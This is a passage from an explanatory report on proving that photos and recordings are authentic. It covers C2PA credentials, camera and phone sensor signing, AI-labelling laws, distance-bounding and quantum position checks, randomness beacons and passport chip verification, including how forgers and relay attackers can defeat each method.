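One of their examples requires no false statement. An attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real news photograph of soldiers, and the tool correctly signs the result as modified by AI. A website that reduces this to an "AI" label will lead many viewers to dismiss the whole picture. Someone caught on camera could use the label to discredit the picture. Young and colleagues suggest showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the area that changed, so that viewers can see that the tool changed a patch of sky and not the soldiers.

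In the opposite case, a stolen certificate makes an AI image look as if a camera took it. Defending against this requires someone to report the theft and validators to update their lists, which is where the Nikon response failed.

### Manifests that never reach the viewer

Most people see pictures on social media, where platforms routinely remove manifests when they re-encode uploads, without meaning to deceive. C2PA says it offers no protection against someone removing a manifest completely. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it wasn't real. That was one video, more than a year ago, but in January 2026 Young and colleagues also found vastly different approaches across platforms.

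Adoption is also uneven among image generators and cameras. An audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators and C2PA-style labelling in 18%. Sony co-chairs C2PA, but as of December 2026 its *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still pictures and not video. It uses depth to check that the camera photographed a solid subject and not a screen.

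The camera makers have also partnered with different news agencies. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* lists Sony with the Associated Press, Canon with Reuters, and Nikon with Agence France-Presse, and warns that separate systems would undermine the goal of a universal standard.

### What the law now requires

European and Californian laws have started to force the issue. The table gives the main dates.

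| Date | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: providers of new generative AI systems | Mark output as AI-made in a machine-readable way |
| August 2026 | California: providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in output, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: providers of systems already on sale before 2 August | The same marking duty as for new systems |
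| January 2027 | California: large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it where feasible, and show it to users |
| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users include provenance data in what they capture |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the four-month grace period for older systems, which has just ended. The maximum fine for breaking the marking rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Californian dates come from Young and colleagues, who gave them in January 2026, when legislators were still amending the law.

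The EU doesn't prescribe C2PA. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June to help companies comply. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code's main tools are signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark that is difficult to remove, with fingerprints and logs as extras.

The European marking duty covers AI output, so it does not directly help photographers prove that a picture is real. California's 2028 rule does, and the state's platform rule should reduce the stripping of manifests. Young and colleagues object that the Californian law calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which nobody can yet deliver against a skilled attacker. They also object that it may lead platforms to display any provenance data in a common format, including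 ordinary date and location metadata that anyone can edit.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters' best argument is that signed provenance protects honest people whose real recordings are called fake. Young and colleagues call a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against such claims. Supporters can also argue that the known faults are repairable. The revocation check worked on the Nikon forgeries once Horshack switched it on, and C2PA could require it in the next version. In joint guidance mentioned by Nemecek and colleagues, the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts accept that C2PA strengthens attribution but warn that it depends on wide adoption.

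Golaszewski and colleagues accept the idea but think people are relying on it too early. They advise against using C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, and argue that a wrongly trusted credential could do more damage than none. Goedecke objects that the system only works if nearly everything carries a signature.

A simple calculation supports Goedecke's point about missing manifests. Suppose a news desk thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or fake, and that no fake has a valid manifest. If 1% of genuine clips arrive with a manifest, a missing one raises the chance that the clip is fake from 50% to 50.3%. If 95% do, it raises the chance to 95%. Platforms strip manifests, so the real situation stays close to the first case no matter how many cameras sign their footage.

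A valid manifest can be strong evidence even when few people use manifests, but forgeries then weaken that evidence more. If there are equal numbers of genuine and fake clips, and one genuine clip in 100 and one fake in 1,000 have valid manifests, about one in 11 of the clips that pass is fake. If 95% of genuine clips had manifests and the number of forgeries stayed the same, it would be about one in 950. So a flaw like Nikon's is most damaging now, while signing is rare.

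Wide adoption of signing would lead viewers to distrust anything unsigned. Young and colleagues worry that others could dismiss footage of human rights abuses filmed by people without access to formal provenance tools. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* treats provenance records as a new source of data for companies to store and use, so a witness whose phone can sign footage may have good reason to turn the feature off.

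## Can a camera's hardware vouch for what the lens saw?

Nikon's Z6III signed a picture that another camera had taken, without anyone stealing its signing key. A secure chip, which Young and colleagues recommend for cameras, would not have prevented this alone, because the chip signs whatever the camera's software gives it. The reliability of a camera's signature therefore depends on how well every step between the lens and the key is protected.

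Engineers have worked on this problem for more than 30 years. Gary Friedman of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed a "trustworthy digital camera" with its own private key in 1993. Canon and Nikon sold cameras that authenticated their pictures in the 2000s, but outsiders had broken both systems by 2011. Google and Apple have since tried the same with phones, and they put the signature in different places.

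### How a chip vouches for a phone

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own identity and state, backed by a key held in its hardware. On a phone it works roughly like this:

1. A security chip generates a private key from random numbers and never releases it.
2. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. Whenever the phone starts, each layer of software checks the signature on the next layer before running it, and the hardware records the result.
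4. When an app needs to prove where it is running, the chip makes a new key for that app. It then signs a report containing the new public key, the app's identity, the state of the phone's software and a random number that the verifier has just chosen.
5. The verifier follows the certificates back to the maker, checks that nobody has revoked them, and compares the software with the versions it accepts. It also looks for its own random number, so an attacker can't reuse an old report.

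If everything matches, the verifier can treat signatures made with the new key as coming from that app on a genuine phone. A bank can use the same check against injection attacks, because a phone emulator running on a server has no certified chip to sign the report.

The report describes the software the phone started with. If the owner unlocks the phone in the way the maker allows, the report shows it and the verifier can refuse. But if an attacker uses a flaw in the approved software to take control after the phone starts, the report still shows only the approved software.

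### Between the lens and the key

In an ordinary phone, the sensor sends its readings over a short connection to the main processor, which turns them into a finished picture. The operating system holds that picture in memory, the camera app computes its hash, and the security chip signs the hash. The chip receives only the hash, 256 bits that look equally random whether the picture is a photograph of a flooded street or a generated image of one.

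An attacker can therefore substitute false data anywhere before the hash. In its design post for the iPhone 18 Pro's signing system, Apple (2026) identifies two weak points in earlier systems. An attacker can inject pixel data through the connection from the sensor, or take control of the operating system and alter the image before it is signed. Apple was promoting a rival product, but Google acknowledges much the same weakness in the operating system.

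Phone makers solved a version of this problem years ago for faces and fingerprints. Apple's security guide describes a secure connection from the biometric sensor to the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's separate security processor, which compares the face or finger with a stored template. This approach is hard to apply to photographs. A face check ends in a yes or a no, but a photograph has to leave the protected hardware and be heavily processed before anyone can look at it. The sensor could sign its raw readings, but people can't view those directly. The phone could sign the finished picture instead, but then all the processing software has to be trustworthy.

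| Step | Pixel 10 | iPhone 18 Pro in Reference mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to processor | Relies on the phone's software and hardware staying intact | Sensor signs the pixels first |
| Processing into a viewable picture | Phone's software | Apple's servers |
| Final signature | Key in the phone, used once | Apple's signing service |
| Capture time | Protected clock in the phone | Two timestamps from Apple |
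| Scene in front of the lens | Unprotected | Unprotected |

### The Pixel 10

Google launched the Pixel 10 in 2025 with C2PA signing built into the camera app, which attaches a manifest to every JPEG photo. The Titan M2 chip protects the keys. Google's certificate authority uses attestation to confirm that a request comes from the genuine camera app on a secure device, then certifies the app's signing key. A newspaper that later checks the photo sees the certificate but not the attestation, so it relies on Google having done the check properly.

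The camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest that C2PA's conformance programme defines. The programme relies largely on companies' own reports, so the level is better evidence of how the app is designed than of how well it resists attack.

Much of Google's effort went into privacy. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, anyone could use the key to link an anonymous photo of police violence to a holiday photo posted under someone's name. The Pixel therefore uses each key and certificate for only one image. Google's certificate authority also checks requests without requiring a user account and doesn't log the internet addresses they come from.

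The phone can also give pictures a signed timestamp without a connection. It keeps a protected clock, separate from the one the user can change, and synchronises it when online. The clock keeps running offline for as long as the phone stays switched on.

Google writes that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the phone's operating system, and that both need the latest security patches. Google is working with C2PA on higher levels that would move the protection further into the hardware.

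*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, an August 2026 blog post, describes using a software flaw to take full control of a flagship Google phone, enough to make it sign fake pictures. Attestation misses this case because the phone had started with approved software.

Some defenders of camera signing think such attacks matter little. Most people who post fakes don't bother to remove a visible watermark, so very few will break into a phone to get a signature. Critics reply that one person with a compromised phone could sign pictures for thousands of customers, and that people who learn to trust a badge because it is nearly always right will also trust it when somebody has paid to beat it. The critics seem right about elections, court cases and large payments, where a forger has a reason to pay, while the defenders are probably right about everyday fakes.

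### Apple Reference Image

Apple Reference Image, a feature of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, signs the pixels before the phone's software can touch them. Apple (2026) announced it on 9 September 2026, and the phones went on sale on 18 September from $1,199.

Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each camera sensor generates its own private key when it first runs on the production line, and Apple certifies only the public key. Apple also records which Secure Enclave belongs with which sensor. Gregory has worked on trusted capture tools for human rights groups for about 15 years, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

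The photographer has to choose the new Reference mode. The sensor then restarts in a state in which its own firmware can't change the pixels, and it signs the raw readings immediately after capture. The Secure Enclave, which can't change the pixels either, separately signs information that comes from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom. The phone stores the result as a "digital negative", a raw file that nobody can alter without breaking the signature.

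The phone waits until the user asks Apple to develop the negative, then sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers designed so that Apple's own staff can't see the data being processed. The servers check both signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. They then fill in the colours, adjust the tones and compress the picture into a JPEG. The user ends up with the normal photo, which they can edit freely, and a reference image that shows what the sensor recorded, including anything they later erase from the photo, such as a bystander.

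Apple's servers sign every reference image with the same Apple signature. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the signature combines RSA-3072, a conventional method, with ML-DSA-87, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Requiring a forger to break both is sensible for photographs that may still matter in 30 years.

This closes the gap that defeated the Google phone. An attacker who controls the iPhone's operating system can delete a negative but can't put false pixels into it, because the sensor has already signed the real ones. Losing control of the operating system is a realistic threat. In October 2026, iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that researchers had bypassed a memory protection Apple built to stop spyware, and that Apple had responded with an update.

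But the protection covers only still photos from the main camera, and the user has to turn it on. At launch it wasn't available in China, and people in the EU could develop and view reference images but couldn't capture them. A bystander who grabs their phone to photograph an explosion will probably use the normal mode, while a Pixel would sign the same shot automatically.

Apple also chose not to use C2PA. Other apps can display reference images through tools Apple provides for its own operating systems, which adds another to the separate systems heise warned about.

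Press coverage and commentary from September and early October 2026 mentioned no independent tests of Reference Image. Apple promises that experts can examine the software that develops the negatives (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*), but researchers can't examine the production line where the sensors generate their keys.

### Two bounds on the time

The two companies also handle time differently. A C2PA timestamp shows that a signature existed by a certain moment, but not that the picture was new. Apple also gives a lower bound on the time.

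The phone fetches a signed token from Apple's time service about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. When the user takes a picture, the sensor signs that token together with the pixels. Nobody could have known the token before Apple issued it, so the signed data can't be older than the token. After the capture, the phone obtains a second token to show that the picture existed by then.

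Suppose the phone received a token at 14:02, the user took the picture at 14:09 and a second token arrived at 14:10. The reference image then shows that the capture happened between 14:02 and 14:10. If the phone had no connection until 08:00 the next morning, the upper bound would be 08:00, and the window would be almost 18 hours wide. If the system can't confirm a lower bound, it uses 31 March 2026, according to iMagazine's *Apple Reference Image* (2026). If it has no upper bound, it uses the time of development.

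The Pixel's clock gives a more precise time offline than Apple's window, which can be wide, but the verifier has to trust the phone to keep that time. Apple's window doesn't depend on any clock in the phone. It would have given the Las Vegas Christmas photographs the trustworthy date they lacked, provided that its lower bound fell after the supposed trip.

Two-sided bounds on capture time also limit the damage if someone breaks the hardware later. In *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*, Mendes (June 2026) reported a flaw in the start-up code of iPhone chips from 2018 and 2019. That code is permanently written into the silicon, so no update can repair it. The iPhone 18 Pro uses a much newer chip, but someone could find a similar flaw in its sensor in 2034. If nobody could carry out the attack before then, it can't have produced a picture whose capture time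 has an upper bound in 2026, as long as Apple's time service stayed secure.

### Who can cancel a picture

Apple expects some forgeries to get through, so it has built a way to revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor. Schneier (2026) quotes the details in *Apple's Verified Photography System*. The revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor produced which photo, without access to the images. Devices download the list of revoked pictures and search it themselves, so Apple doesn't learn which photo someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues proposed much the same for C2PA, but the C2PA specification forbids it.

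Google says its credentials don't let anyone, including Google, link two of a user's pictures. If so, Google presumably can't find and cancel everything that a compromised phone has signed. Apple can, but only because it keeps the linking record that Google avoids, which makes its privacy weaker. A photographer who fears a government with legal power over the phone maker may prefer Google's design, while a newspaper may prefer Apple's if its main worry is forgers.

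Apple's record isn't public. Schneier writes in his summary of the system that it can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but Apple requires that an outside observer not be able to tell. The signatures may well meet that requirement, but sensor noise can also link two pictures. Loison and colleagues used it to match most pictures to the right iPhone, even after the phone's heavy processing. A reference image goes through less processing, so it may carry the noise pattern more clearly, unless Apple's servers remove it.

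The anonymity also starts only after development. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* reports, citing Apple's privacy text, that sharing all of a photo's data may pass on unique hardware identifiers and the parts of the frame that the user cropped out. A witness in a war zone who sends a journalist an undeveloped negative could reveal which phone took the photo. To avoid this, they would first need to connect to Apple's servers.

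The power to revoke a picture's authentication also creates a risk. MacRumors reported in *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) that Apple may refuse to authenticate pictures from a sensor it suspects, and may withdraw past authentications. A reader of Schneier's blog asked what would stop somebody from compromising a journalist's phone to get all its evidence thrown out. Revoking only the false pictures would limit the harm, if Apple could identify them.

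### How signing hardware has failed before

Canon's authentication system was for users such as police forces and insurers, who needed to show that nobody had altered a picture. In November 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov of the Russian security company ElcomSoft showed that outsiders could extract the secret keys from Canon's cameras. ElcomSoft published fakes that Canon's verification kit accepted as original, including one of a Soviet flag on the Moon. Sklyarov thought that Canon could not fix the cameras it had already sold. In April 2011 ElcomSoft also extracted the key that Nikon's cameras used to sign pictures.

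In both cases the cameras stored the keys where their ordinary software could reach them. Current phones protect keys much better because their security chips are designed to use a key without revealing it. Even so, attestation keys from Android phones have repeatedly leaked online, and people use them to make modified phones look untouched.

Google publishes a list of revoked attestation keys, but revoking a leaked key could once penalise a whole batch of honest users. Android's rules let a maker load the same key into 100,000 phones or more, so that the key wouldn't identify an individual owner. Phones that launched with Android 13 or later, including the Pixel 10, instead get short-lived certificates from Google for their own keys, so a leaked key is less useful and the leak is easier to contain.

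Servers have had similar trouble. Companies that process confidential data in the cloud use enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can attest to what they are running. In 2025 several university teams defeated enclaves from Intel and AMD by attaching their own hardware to a server's memory. One team built its device for about $50. Another, which attacked the newest type of memory, spent less than $1,000 and extracted the keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to resist attacks by someone with physical access to the machine.

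These results don't apply directly to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple originally built on its own chips in its own data centres. But in June 2026 Apple said it would also run new Apple Intelligence workloads on Google's cloud, working with Google and Nvidia. If Apple ever develops reference images in another company's data centres, these physical attacks will be more relevant.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers that earned its discoverer $150,000. The flaw shows that the servers are among the things that have to work, though the post dates from July, before Reference Image went on sale, and is not evidence that anyone could forge a picture. Since all reference images carry the same signature, a server failure would be much worse than the loss of one phone's key.

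In the public record, camera signing was proposed in 1993, first defeated in 2010, and first done inside a phone's sensor in 2026. Apple's design fixes both the fault that let ElcomSoft take the cameras' keys and the one exploited in the August post.

### Photographing a screen

A photograph of a generated image on a good monitor fits Apple's promise of "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor". It passes every check because the sensor's key is genuine, the pixels are unaltered and the time is correct. Better keys don't help, because the fake image reaches the sensor as light. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this problem within days of Apple's design post.

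The verifier has to look for signs of the screen instead. The best-known sign is the interference bands between the screen's pixel grid and the sensor's. Thongkamwitoon, Muammar and Dragotti showed in 2015 that a careful forger can avoid these bands, so they built a detector that measured the blur at the edges of objects, since a re-recorded image has passed through two cameras and a screen. It caught over 99% of more than 2,500 high-quality re-recordings and correctly passed 94% of ordinary photos.

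That is a good laboratory result, but a company couldn't use it to cancel pictures. If 100 of every 100,000 signed photos were photos of a screen, the detector would catch about 99 of them and also flag nearly 6,000 genuine ones. Screens have also become much sharper since 2015.

Depth can also help distinguish a real scene from a photographed screen, because a screen is flat, and Sony's cameras already check for it. Judging by the optics, the system is probably not tamper-proof, although Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* calls it that.

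Many cameras focus by comparing two views of the scene, one through each half of the lens. The views line up for anything in focus and shift apart for things nearer or further away. The shift on the sensor is roughly:

shift = f × b × (1/Z₀ − 1/Z)

Here f is the focal length, b is the distance between the centres of the two halves, Z₀ is the distance in focus and Z is the distance of the other object. Take a camera with a 50 mm lens, a b of 10 mm and pixels 0.005 mm wide. If a person in focus stands at 2 metres and the wall behind is at 4 metres, the wall shifts by 500 × (1/2,000 − 1/4,000) = 0.125 mm, or 25 pixels. A phone's lens is much smaller. With an f of 7 mm, a b of 1.6 mm and pixels 0.0012 mm wide, the results are:

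| Scene | Shift in the large camera | Shift in the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Person at 2 m, wall at 4 m | 25 pixels | About 2 pixels |
| Building at 50 m, another at 100 m | 1 pixel | About 0.1 pixels |
| Any picture on a flat screen facing the camera | 0 | 0 |

A depth check works well for a meeting or a portrait, particularly with a large lens. It is much weaker for a skyline, a distant column of smoke or an airliner burning on the far side of an airfield, because a genuine photo of those shows almost as little variation in depth as a photo of a screen. Phone laser scanners have the same limitation, since those on recent Pro iPhones reach only about five metres.

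A signed record of the lens's focus distance can help where depth data fails. A lens focused at 60 cm can't take a sharp picture of a distant airliner, so the record would reveal that the airliner was on a nearby monitor. Depth data also can't reveal a staged event, because a staged scene is as solid as a real one.

Apple runs its own check on the raw data, using an AI model that, according to Gregory, scores whether each negative has the physical characteristics expected of Apple's sensors. If a series of pictures from one sensor drifts too far from what is expected, Apple can revoke them all. Apple keeps the model's workings secret and doesn't specify in its design paper whether the model also looks for photographed screens, although Gregory notes that other capture apps have done so for some time.

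Someone running such a check on signed raw data has two advantages over a news desk examining a viral clip. The forger can't hide the traces by shrinking or compressing the file, because either would break the sensor's signature. The forger also can't practise in private, as they could against a public detector, because Apple scores each negative and the phone can lose its standing after a run of suspicious ones. An honest photographer with an unusual sensor or subject runs the same risk and can't find out why the model flagged the images.

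## What can distance, time and independent records prove?

A photograph of a screen can pass every check on a camera's cryptographic keys. A verifier can instead test whether a device is within a few metres, whether a recording existed at a certain minute, or whether independent records agree with it. Better image generators don't help a forger send a signal faster than light or change a satellite company's archive, so the forger has to attack these checks in other ways.

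### Measuring distance with a clock

No signal travels faster than light, so a fast enough reply must come from nearby. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, which they had presented at a conference in 1993, turned this into a test. The verifier sends an unpredictable challenge to a device, starts a clock, and stops it when the correct reply arrives. The device can't be further away than this:

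distance ≤ c × (round trip − processing time) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond, and the formula halves the distance because the signal travels out and back. A timing error of one nanosecond therefore moves the limit by 15 cm. Suppose a car challenges its key, the round trip takes 1,040 nanoseconds, and the key takes 1,000 of them to prepare its reply. The remaining 40 nanoseconds put the key within six metres of the car.

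The processing time is the weak term in the calculation. If the car allows 1,000 nanoseconds for processing but a cheat builds a key that replies in 200, the key can be 120 metres further away than it seems. Designers therefore make the timed step very simple. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) describes a standard version by Hancke and Kuhn, in which the two devices share a secret key. Before the timing starts, they exchange fresh random numbers, and each uses the key to compute the same two strings of bits. In every timed round the verifier sends a 0 or a 1, and the other device only has to look up the next bit, from the first string for a 0 or the second for a 1, and send it back.

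An attacker without the key can question the genuine device early by guessing which string the verifier will choose in each round. Half of these guesses are right, and when one is wrong the attacker still has an even chance of guessing the bit, so the attacker passes each round three times in four. The chance of passing all 64 rounds is about one in 100 million.

Distance bounding was a response to relay attacks, in which an attacker forwards messages between two honest devices that are far apart. The keys and signatures are all genuine, so cryptography alone doesn't reveal the relay. *Analysis of NGate malware campaign (NFC relay)* (Ratajczak, 2025) describes criminals who targeted customers of Polish banks and could withdraw cash with a victim's card while the victim was still holding it. Kaspersky, a security company, blocked 35,600 attacks on Android phones by malware of this type in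 the first four months of 2026, up from 12,300 a year earlier (IT-Online, 2026). A cash machine that timed the card's replies to the nanosecond would detect the relay, because each extra millisecond of internet delay would make the card appear 150 kilometres farther away.

The radio hardware also has to measure time correctly. Many phones and cars measure distance with ultra-wideband radio, which sends very short pulses. *Ghost Peak* (Leu, Camurati and colleagues, 2021) used a $65 device and no secret keys to make Apple's ranging chips, paired with each other or with other makers' chips, report a distance of 0 metres when they were 12 metres apart. The attack worked up to 4% of the time. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. *Resilient Random Time-hopping Reply against Distance Attacks in UWB Ranging* (Gou, Yu and Wu, 2024) proposed varying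 the delay before each reply in a way that only the two genuine devices can predict, which cut the success rate below 0.01% in tests.

### What a nearby reply leaves open

Even perfect timing locates only a device, not its owner. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) distinguishes three kinds of cheating. In distance fraud, a device's owner pretends it is closer than it is. In mafia fraud, an outsider relays messages between two honest parties, as in Poland. In terrorist fraud, the owner helps an accomplice near the verifier pass the test without giving them the key.

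The last of these is hard to prevent because the owner wants it to happen. If an employee lends a phone to a friend in the office, the phone will pass any distance check. Of the more general defences the 2009 paper compares, only isolation works against all three frauds. Isolation means cutting the device off from outside signals while the verifier tests it, for example in a shielded box.

Distance bounding also doesn't suit an ordinary video call. The test needs a direct signal and a reply within nanoseconds, but internet connections add a varying delay of milliseconds. A correct reply after 20 milliseconds shows only that something holding the right key is within 3,000 kilometres. Such a test could still expose a caller who claims to be in the next room but is on another continent, unless an accomplice is nearby.

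### Accomplices on both sides

A single verifier can only show that a device is inside a circle. To test an exact position, several verifiers send challenges that arrive there at the same moment, and the device must combine them into one answer. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009), in *Position Based Cryptography*, proved that no such test is secure in the standard model, where attackers can cooperate and copy whatever they receive. Their proof also showed that the earlier proposals were insecure.

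Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, explain the problem with two accomplices. Put verifiers A and B two kilometres apart and suppose that a device claims to be halfway between them. Light covers a kilometre in about 3.3 microseconds (millionths of a second), so an honest answer reaches both verifiers after 6.7 microseconds. Now put one accomplice 500 metres from A and the other 500 metres from B, with nobody in the middle:

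| Event | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Each accomplice copies the nearer verifier's challenge and lets it travel on | 1.7 |
| Each accomplice receives the other verifier's challenge and works out the answer | 5.0 |
| Each verifier receives the answer from the nearer accomplice | 6.7 |

The answers are correct and arrive on time. Shared secret keys can make this attack harder, but Kavuri and colleagues point out that security then depends on those keys and on trusted hardware. Chandran and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that attackers can store only part of a large burst of data. That assumption may be reasonable when the attacker has only a small device, but it is less so when the attacker is a government.

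### Quantum position checks

The accomplices succeed because they can keep a copy of a challenge and pass it on. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, such as the polarisation of a single photon. In a typical quantum check, a verifier sends the device a photon, and ordinary challenges from both sides together determine how to measure it. An accomplice who intercepts the photon doesn't yet know which measurement to make. By the time the other challenge arrives, only one accomplice has the photon, and it's too late to get the right result to both verifiers.

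*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) proved that attackers who share unlimited entanglement can defeat any position check, including quantum ones. Entanglement links particles so that their measurement results agree more closely than any ordinary plan made in advance could achieve. It is hard to produce and store, so designers now try to build checks that require far more of it from attackers than from the honest device.

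Three experiments reported in 2026 have demonstrated position verification. *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary laser pulses instead of single photons. In *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, 2026), by a team from JPMorganChase and the quantum networking company Qunnect, the device being tested produces the photons, so losing some in the fibre on the way to the verifier doesn't weaken the check.

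| Experiment | Scale | Result | Attackers it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-Yuan and colleagues | Verifiers 2 km apart | Position known to within 75 m | Those with limited entanglement |
| Kavuri and colleagues | Verifiers 195 m apart | Position region 2.47 times smaller, along the line between the verifiers, than any non-quantum check allows | Those with almost no entanglement, even if they supplied the quantum hardware |
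| Kon and colleagues | Device about 60 m from each verifier | Position confirmed after 22 minutes of data | Those who treat every round separately and have limited computing access |

Tiny delays account for most of the imprecision. In the two-kilometre experiment, the device took 117 nanoseconds to look up which measurement to make, which alone widened the region by about 35 metres. Fan-Yuan and colleagues also needed superconducting detectors and hollow-core fibre, in which light travels almost as fast as in a vacuum. Kon and colleagues used standard commercial parts but accepted a one-in-100 chance that a cheat would pass. They expect better hardware to bring the time below a second.

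All three teams have payments or similar uses in mind, such as showing that a transaction came from a particular bank branch. The checks could eventually be valuable there, but they do little for a news desk, because confirming that a device was on a certain street shows nothing about the picture it sent.

### The earliest and latest time

Kidnappers used to photograph hostages with that day's newspaper to prove that the photo wasn't taken earlier. A public random number does this more precisely. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a prototype service that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each release has a sequence number, a time, a signature and the hash of the previous release, so even NIST can't secretly change an old value. Like Apple's time token, the number sets an earliest time for any recording that depends on it. Infowarrior's copy of the original announcement,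 *NIST Randomness Beacon*, adds that people can present this proof offline, years later.

NIST itself could in principle know a number early. A cautious person can combine values from several beacons in different countries, so that all the operators would have to collude to know the result early.

A trusted timestamp on the file's hash sets the latest time the file could have been made, as it does for the phones in the previous section. In a 2013 mailing-list exchange, the computer scientist Peter Gutmann suggested a version without cryptography, in which a photo of somebody on top of the World Trade Center can't be later than 11 September 2001. Leichter (2013) replied to him in *NIST Randomness Beacon*. An image generator can now draw the towers on request, so the argument works only if the verifier already trusts the photo, a weakness that a signed hash doesn't have.

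Here is how the two limits work together. A campaigner in a village wants to show that she is alive and free to speak:

- **14:03:00.** The beacon publishes a new value, and she copies its first eight characters onto a card.
- **14:03:10.** She starts filming herself with the card in her hand, and speaks for a minute.
- **14:04:10.** She stops, and the phone computes the file's hash.
- **14:04:20.** A time-stamping service signs the hash.

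Eight hexadecimal characters can take about 4.3 billion values, so a lucky guess is extremely unlikely. If the card was really there throughout, she made the recording within an 80-second window, which rules out last year's footage and anything her captors prepared last week.

An 80-second window doesn't exclude a fast generator. A model that takes ten seconds to make each second of video can produce only eight seconds in that time, but one that runs in real time can finish a whole minute with 20 seconds to spare. Narrowing the window doesn't solve this, because the campaigner's phone needs 60 seconds to record a minute of speech, which is also long enough for the real-time model. The forger can also prepare her face, her voice and the room days ahead and leave only the writing on the card until the end.

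Face-swap software already runs in real time, so the time window doesn't stop a forger who has a stand-in hold a real card. The number also rules out an earlier recording date only for footage that depends on it. If the card appears only in the first five seconds, the rest may be older footage that the forger joined on.

The upper limit is more useful against fakes made after an event. If somebody timestamps a clip of an explosion two minutes after the blast, a forger who didn't know about it in advance had only those two minutes to make the clip. The verifier should still ask how many files the same person timestamped, because someone could timestamp 50 invented versions of tomorrow's news tonight and show only the one that came closest.

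### A picture of a document and the key inside it

Most remote checks begin with a photograph of an identity document, and a forger can imitate that picture too. The Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), the US government test whose liveness results appeared earlier, also covered software that judges these photographs. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none of the seven systems was robust. Five accepted too many fake documents and four rejected too many genuine ones. One rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

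The best system met the minimum standard on all three measures and missed only a stricter goal for false rejections. Microblink later identified itself as the maker. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. Incode's system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fakes. If each fake's chance of acceptance were independent, a fraudster with ten fakes would get at least one past Incode's system 77% of the time, and past Microblink's about 8% of the time.

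Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* says the minimum standard allows an error rate of up to 10% for each kind of error, which is lenient for a bank. In an earlier round, the government tested 12 document systems and kept the error rates secret to avoid helping fraudsters, though an official called them "quite large", according to Biometric Update.

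A modern passport also contains a chip that a phone can read from a few centimetres away. Trail of Bits' *The cryptography behind electronic passports* (2025) describes two separate things to check.

A passport's chip stores the holder's details and photo, along with a list of their hashes signed by the issuing country. Changing the photo breaks the signature, and a forger can't make a new one without a key certified by that country. Belgium issued the first passport to the international standard in 2004, and Trail of Bits says this part of the standard still meets its aims without changes. But the signature doesn't prevent copying. Anyone who has read the chip can put the same data and signature on another one, and the copy will pass the signature check.

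Many passport chips hold a private key that never leaves them, and the issuing country signs the matching public key with the rest of the chip's data. The passport reader sends a fresh challenge that only the original chip can answer, so a photograph of the passport, a copied chip or a perfect generated image of the photo page would fail.

Inspectors don't always make this second check. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets passport standards, requires the signature but lets each country decide whether to protect chips against copying. A passport can last ten years, so unprotected chips will stay in use long after a country adds the protection. If a website checks only the signature, a hotel clerk who once read a guest's chip could impersonate the guest. If the website also challenges the key, the answer shows that the chip took part, but not where it was. With the older method, an attacker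 can relay a chip's signed reply from somewhere else, and neither method measures distance, unlike Brands and Chaum's. Some critics worried that a border post could use the signed replies to prove where a passport had been. Trail of Bits replies that this proof would depend on trusting the border post about the time and place.

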